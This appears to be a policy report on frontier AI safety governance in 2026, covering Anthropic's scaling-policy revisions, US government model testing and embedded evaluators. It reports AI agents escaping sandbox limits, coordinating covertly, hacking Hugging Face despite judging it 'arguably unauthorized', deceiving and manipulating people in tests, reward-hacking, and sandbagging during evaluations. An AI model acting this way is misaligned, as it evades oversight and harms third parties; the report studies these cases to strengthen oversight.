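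The objection still has force, because a company could use the same replies to dismiss any alarm, much as people played down chess and Go once computers had mastered them. A less disruptive response would be easier to justify than a pause. Before a model crosses a tripwire, its developer could state what evidence would show that the tripwire was badly chosen. If the model then crossed it, the developer would have to produce that evidence or install the safeguards.

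## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in practice

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish tripwires for its own work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023, and the company had revised it eight times by July 2026. In that time, Anthropic added safeguards because a model came close to a tripwire. It also reworded other tripwires and gave up its promise to pause.

### The 2023 policy and its safety levels

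Anthropic modeled the levels in its first policy on biosafety levels, which set out how carefully laboratories must handle different pathogens. AI Safety Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots available at the time, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but offered little that a search engine did not. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic had not yet defined Level 4 but promised to do so before it had a Level 3 model.

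Each level set requirements for protecting the model's weights and for releasing it. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment was voluntary, and Anthropic's board could change it.

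### Level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied Level 3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

In one of Anthropic's tests, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded them. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. The groups were small, and writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic had been able to rule out that any earlier model had crossed the tripwire. It said it could not do so for Opus 4, but it did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed it.

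That was enough because Anthropic had, from October 2024, required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so an inconclusive result counted in favour of adding safeguards. A false alarm was also tolerable because Anthropic could release the model on schedule with the safeguards in place.

The most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block those that would help with such weapons. In 2024, Anthropic had planned three other layers: access rules that let vetted users work with fewer restrictions, slower monitoring in which a model that is cheap to run passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules). To protect the weights, the company required two people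 to approve access and limited how fast data could leave its servers.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users finding a jailbreak. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it first had to meet it.

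Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the classifiers had also had a gap from the start. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges before Anthropic closed the gap in April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the exchanges never reached a reviewer.

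Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap meant that Anthropic had only partly met its best-known commitment for eleven months without realising it. The company thinks the gap very probably did no harm, but says it makes other undiscovered gaps more likely.

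### Eight revisions

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's update page record what changed and, in most cases, why.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research; extends the testing interval from three months to six; drops the fixed sixfold buffer | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, and nobody could predict the right buffer |
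| 2.1, March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds one for state weapons programmes; drops the duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from Level 3 security | Jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse than theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the unilateral commitment to pause; introduces Risk Reports and a safety roadmap | One company cannot control the risk if its rivals carry on |
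| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None recorded |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | To match the threat more closely |
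| 3.4, July 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold; limits who inside the company must see fully unredacted reports | The threshold was hard to define, and some evidence was highly sensitive |

In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had breached the policy by finishing one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and those in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged the added risk to be minimal, then doubled the testing interval and removed the buffer.

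Each change makes sense alone, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability and a false figure for the buffer doesn't help. They are harder to defend together, because a company that tests half as often needs a larger buffer. Version 3.4 sets a fixed schedule for reports instead of tests. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

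The May 2026 revision replaced a threshold for novel weapons that Anthropic's models may already have met. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" capable groups, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a weapons project would otherwise have to recruit. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help to the relevant groups but did not meet the new threshold.

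The revision also made the threshold stricter in one respect. The new threshold includes weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, while Anthropic's safety roadmap, which still has the "significantly help" wording, refers to weapons far more damaging than that. Crossing the new threshold would not have stopped a release. In that case, Anthropic plans to extend its Level 3 protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats.

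### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

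Anthropic kept two conditional commitments to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

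Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless rival, when Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Yet commercial pressure is strongest in a close race, so a binding promise would make the most difference then.

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a commitment it would not honour, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz also gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change, but thought the company had replaced firm barriers with arguments that only Anthropic had to find reasonable.

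Anthropic's honesty is useful because governments might otherwise have relied on a pause that was never going to happen. But the old promise to pause also gave employees and the public a standard to hold the company to. Anthropic dropped it before having to decide whether to pause for any model, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it.

### What the Risk Reports add

Anthropic now relies more on disclosure and less on the threat of a pause. Each Risk Report describes what the company's models can do, its safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. The reports must cover internal models that do large-scale autonomous research, which outsiders would otherwise know little about.

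The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and any resulting plans for development or release. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose. People who run the company or work for it therefore make the first decision about whether a model has crossed a tripwire.

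METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic has also corrected the report, which rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It now thinks the right rating was "low".

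In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported the very low rating but made the change to reflect uncertainty.

Anthropic also had its own model Mythos 5 check a draft against internal documents and messages. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that the company had redacted an important incident entirely. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but left the section largely unchanged. A Claude model is not an independent reviewer of Anthropic, but readers could learn from the published criticism that something was missing.

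Few companies volunteer this much damaging information about themselves, and without the reports the public might never have heard of the 133 million exchanges. But the reports include only what Anthropic notices and chooses to reveal. A full outside review is required only if the Trust requests one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and its redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out.

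### When AI speeds up AI research

The policy's most consequential thresholds concern AI that automates AI development. In 2025 there were two, and the lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, but Anthropic still analyses the risk of misalignment, as crossing that threshold would have required.

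There are now two ways to meet the remaining threshold. In the first, Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Faster progress due only to hiring more people or buying more chips would not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

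Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably produce a smaller gain, because research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time.

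The normal rate of progress is an estimate. Anthropic compares current progress with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and excluded one further case. The threshold would not be met if AI tools were dramatically speeding up progress but other factors were slowing it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic excluded this case because it wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, when AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI and each advance speeds up the next.

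The August report assessed the company's position on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. The company concluded that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that the pace of progress had less than doubled. Its clearest tests could no longer measure further improvement because the models had reached the top of the scale.

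*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's Risk Report, calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. No available method can reliably distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2, so the verdict depended on judgement.

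On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this view on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what current models had done. Its assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated a day earlier and found, with some uncertainty, that the model itself did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

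Acting on a forecast is a sensible feature of the rule, because benchmark results show how fast research was moving months ago, and a company that waited for them would respond late. But outsiders have little to check, since Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and a Risk Report with outside review. The company must also keep complete records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage by employees or by the models. By October it had reached one of its related goals, an automated system for finding jailbreaks. In 24 comparisons with outside experts competing for bounties, the system won 23 and tied one.

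The record-keeping was not due until 1 January 2027. In its roadmap, Anthropic had assumed that the threshold might be reached in early 2027, with most of the preparations complete. The safeguards may still be ready before the models they are meant for. But the original policy would have required Anthropic to wait if they were not, whereas now it can miss the date and continue unless one of the conditional commitments applies.

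### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follow the same general design. The table compares how the three companies handle AI research, using the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as crossing | AI could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or automation helps double the pace of progress | For the "Critical" level, AI outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost |
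| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| What must stop | Development and release, but only under the two conditional commitments | Development of a "Critical" model, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | General release and large-scale internal use, until the company accepts a case that the model is safe |

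OpenAI's rule about stopping is the firmest of the three, but it applies at a much higher level of acceleration. A company whose progress had doubled would still be far from the fivefold speed-up that triggers it. OpenAI also has a lower "High" level, at which it must add safeguards before release. It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided it announces the change and judges that relaxing them won't meaningfully add to the risk. All three companies decide for themselves whether they have reached their thresholds.

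The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* surveys twelve companies' policies. It identifies elements including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on release, rules for when to test, and conditions for halting release or development, though not every policy contains them all. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to halt development two months later, so the survey is already out of date on that point.

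### Tripwires that their author can rewrite

Anthropic's record is better than a cynic would expect. In May 2025 the company took on the burden of safeguards without proof of danger, as an if-then commitment is meant to require. It publishes its old policies alongside the new ones, so anyone can see what has changed. But in that case it could add the safeguards and still release the model, and it has never shown that a tripwire would make it forgo a release it badly wanted.

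Anthropic revised the thresholds for novel weapons and AI research within weeks of assessing models that were near them, a pattern that should worry a regulator. Both revisions may have been honest attempts to describe the danger better, since people learn most about a threshold when a model approaches it. But that is also when a company gains most from moving the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart when the same company writes the rule, runs the tests and announces the result.

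At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the release of its newest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The decision is evidence against the view that a company without a binding promise will never slow down. It came less than two weeks after more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement criticising the risks Anthropic was taking (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Hiscott and Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement. Public pressure and the company's own concern about its models may each have contributed to the delay.

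When a company rewords a threshold, it could reduce the suspicion by judging models already in training under both the old and new wording and publishing both results. This modest reform would show readers whether the change affected the result. Another option is to give an outside body a veto over revisions. Under the current rules, Anthropic's board approves them and only has to consult the Trust.

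California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, which could in principle make a voluntary tripwire enforceable. But Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate document, so breaching the Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily breach the plan that the state can enforce.

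## Voluntary government testing in the United States

Companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. A government can reduce this conflict by testing the models itself. The US government began doing more of this testing in 2026, but only with developers' consent and under rules it has mostly kept secret.

### From Claude Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that seemed able to find security flaws in software used around the world. The company let only a small group of partners use it, such as large technology companies and banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risk (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

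On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for the Trump administration, which had until then put rapid innovation ahead of safeguards. According to the consultancy EY, the agreements gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department's standards agency, access to models before release. Some officials wanted a broader system, in which the government would see new models first but could not block them (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)).

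Trump planned to sign an executive order along those lines on 21 May in front of technology executives. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text and feared it would endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a revised version without a ceremony. The early access requested of companies fell from 90 days in an earlier outline to at most 30 in the signed order, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Little else seems to have changed. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) called the shorter period "a minor win for the tech industry" in an otherwise similar order, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described the two versions as nearly identical.

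### What agencies may do with early access

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models". Several agencies must develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and choose the score at which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The definition does not consider training compute or biological capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

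A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, give officials access to it for "up to 30 days" and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days run up to the date when the developer plans to give the model to the other trusted partners. That date may be much earlier than the public release, which news coverage often gave as the end of the period. If Anthropic had released Mythos under these terms, officials could have examined it before the banks received it. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still meet the terms.

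Much of the order concerns defence against cyberattacks. Agencies must help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Early access to a model can be useful even if officials never judge whether it is safe, because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool.

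The order does not let agencies stop a release. It rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models, and a company that takes part does not have to wait for the results before releasing a model.

### The August framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to turn this outline into a working procedure. The White House said the agencies had met the deadline but would not describe the result (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already seen a draft. Officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so companies have had to rely largely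 on memory (Axios, *Scoop*, 9 September 2026).

Outsiders' information comes from people who attended these briefings, who told Axios for its 4 August *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms. One person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Such a definition may be enough for three or four companies in regular contact with officials, but it gives a newcomer little help in deciding whether to volunteer a model.

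During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the results more relevant to the product customers receive. The framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents a model causes before release.

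Open-weight models are excluded. This spares their publishers a new burden, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) found that some feared the exclusion would put them at a disadvantage, because customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. CAISI has shown that it can test such models without their developers' help. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

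### Which models the government has examined

The clearest examples of government involvement predate the framework. Forlini reports that in June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber.

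Semafor reported that the framework was expected to resemble these reviews, but no public record confirms that any model has gone through the framework. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are obvious candidates. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk. Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A staged release would fit the framework, but Google could equally have chosen one on its own.

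The export controls show that a "voluntary" system can still put pressure on companies, because a company that declines a review knows the government has other ways to keep its model off the market. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let officials "weaponize" the policy against companies they were in conflict with. His concern is plausible, since Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract when it announced Mythos.

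### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign.

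The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
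2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The design's strengths include covering training as well as release, and covering biological and chemical risks, which the June order's threshold leaves out. The second layer might have caught the gap at Anthropic that left 133 million contractor exchanges without bioweapon filters, since staff had designed the filters properly but never noticed that they were off. The fourth layer addresses cases where employees find a problem and managers ignore it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's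 models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

However, an auditor who checks whether controls work as intended may not check whether they are strong enough, and the Accord sets no capability threshold for judging this. It also has no deadline for setting up the layers and no penalty for failing to do so. Nobody outside the company has the power under the Accord to stop a release. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

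The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Accord acknowledges that lawmakers might eventually make its measures law. Amodei called the Accord "a start". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu read his response as treating the job as done. If Congress legislates, the Accord could at least provide a structure that the largest companies have already accepted.

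### Why a pass is weak evidence

A test can show that a model is able to do something harmful, or tends to do it, under particular conditions. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and manipulated the people who maintain real projects. The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. The tests established that the models could act this way, but not how often the public versions would, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. Researchers still do not fully understand why the models acted as they did.

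A test that reveals no danger establishes much less than one that does. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and testers catch 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. They will flag 12 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 60% chance of being dangerous. Of the 80 models that pass, 8 are dangerous, so a pass reduces the risk only from 20% to 10%. If testers caught 90% of dangerous models, a pass would reduce it to just under 3%.

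The value of a pass thus depends on how many dangerous models the tests catch, and they probably miss some. Testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability or to find its weaknesses. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, published results on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that testers devised for the same model succeeded 81% of the time. When testers repeated their attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A government team has at most 30 days, whereas users will have months or years, better tools and many more attempts.

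Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. In an exercise that the UK institute ran in 2025, one team trained five models, some of them to hide their ability during tests, and another team could not reliably tell which ones were hiding it. Training a model on a single correct answer brought out hidden ability, but it sometimes improved ordinary models as well, so using it as a detector would cause false alarms. Developers now include the problem in their own assessments. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its analysis of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

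Testing models shortly before release leaves another gap, because developers already use them internally. Nolan reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, during work on an unreleased model. Agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and eventually used it to share partial methods of attack and divide up the work. A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent this.

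The framework's limits on employee access would go further than many earlier proposals by restricting internal use during the review, but they would not cover the months before it. Testing models earlier would help, but the tested version might change before release. To cover both risks, a government would need to test at least twice, once before a company begins using a model widely inside its own systems and again shortly before release.

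### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, also depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. The main difference is that it publishes much more. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that this was becoming harder. For biological misuse, the time its experts needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. These figures show that safeguards are improving but still fail, without revealing how to defeat them.

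### Arguments for and against voluntary testing

The best argument for a voluntary system is speed. CAISI had agreements with several developers before the June order, and the agencies completed the framework within 60 days. As of September, Congress had not passed a law on how companies should report AI incidents. A voluntary process can also change as quickly as the models do, whereas a statute might keep requiring this year's tests after they are out of date.

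Cooperation lets officials study models that outsiders otherwise could not, and companies may share more with a partner than with a regulator who can fine them. In return, government testers can offer the NSA's knowledge of real attacks that companies cannot see. But that expertise is scarce. Defense One reports that the US Tech Force, a programme launched in December 2025 to recruit technical staff, had hired only 10 people by late May. The June order directed the government to hire more cybersecurity specialists.

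Some secrecy is also reasonable. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed hacking benchmarks could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts this but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. He argues that if nobody can check the evaluators' assumptions or competence, approval may look like favouritism and rejection like punishment, so the results give the public little reassurance.

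Secrecy also undermines participation, on which a voluntary system depends. Companies that were not at the August meeting may decline a review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. The White House still had not published the framework the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

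Critics disagree about whether the system is too weak or too strong. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Both could be right, because a company on good terms with officials can ignore an unwelcome result, while one that has fallen out with them may fear export controls if it refuses a review. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to take charge so that the public can question its decisions.

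The White House could fix part of this without new legislation and without disclosing its hacking tests. It could publish the definition of a covered model and a list of the models officials have reviewed. It could also state whether each company made the testers' recommended changes before releasing its model. Companies could still ignore the advice, but their customers would know if they did.

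## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. By the end of September, leading developers had promised to let independent assessors work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees. These embedded evaluators can see much more than most outsiders, but the companies they assess set the terms of their work.

### The Hugging Face incident

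According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test with some of their safeguards reduced. They got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, then searched other organisations' systems for answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a review tied to release would not have covered it. The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

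Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and the break-in did not raise their scores. OpenAI thinks training that rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating may have contributed to the attack, along with tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. An internal team saw them exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, the security team opened an investigation. Its leaders did not know how extensively the agents were communicating, so the team repaired the system and testing resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, 68 days after the agents' first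 message. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had announced the attack by then, without knowing which model was behind it.

One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", has since put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning, quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some training runs.

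Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in its 2026 post *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. An outsider who tests only the model cannot tell whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs, or whether a worrying observation made in May will reach the people who need it in July.

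### Amodei's proposal

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, set out a plan for slowing AI development that began with embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as though the incident had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

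Under the plan, each company would give a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments, and report incidents. They would also help assess models during and after training. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, because a rival would otherwise have to take the company's word for it.

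He cites the banking industry, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison helps explain the access evaluators could have, but it is misleading about their authority. Bank supervisors work for a public agency with legal powers over the bank, and the bank cannot remove them. An evaluator works inside an AI company at the company's invitation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

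Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. On 15 October, the company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). METR will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

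OpenAI has made a similar promise but has moved more slowly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies committed in September to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, and OpenAI has since published principles for outside assessments. By 19 November it had also announced a pilot with Apollo. Jotautaitė's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026) describes the pilot as a step "towards" an embedded evaluation. Both companies had another reason to act, because the White House Accord calls for signatories to use outside auditors or evaluators.

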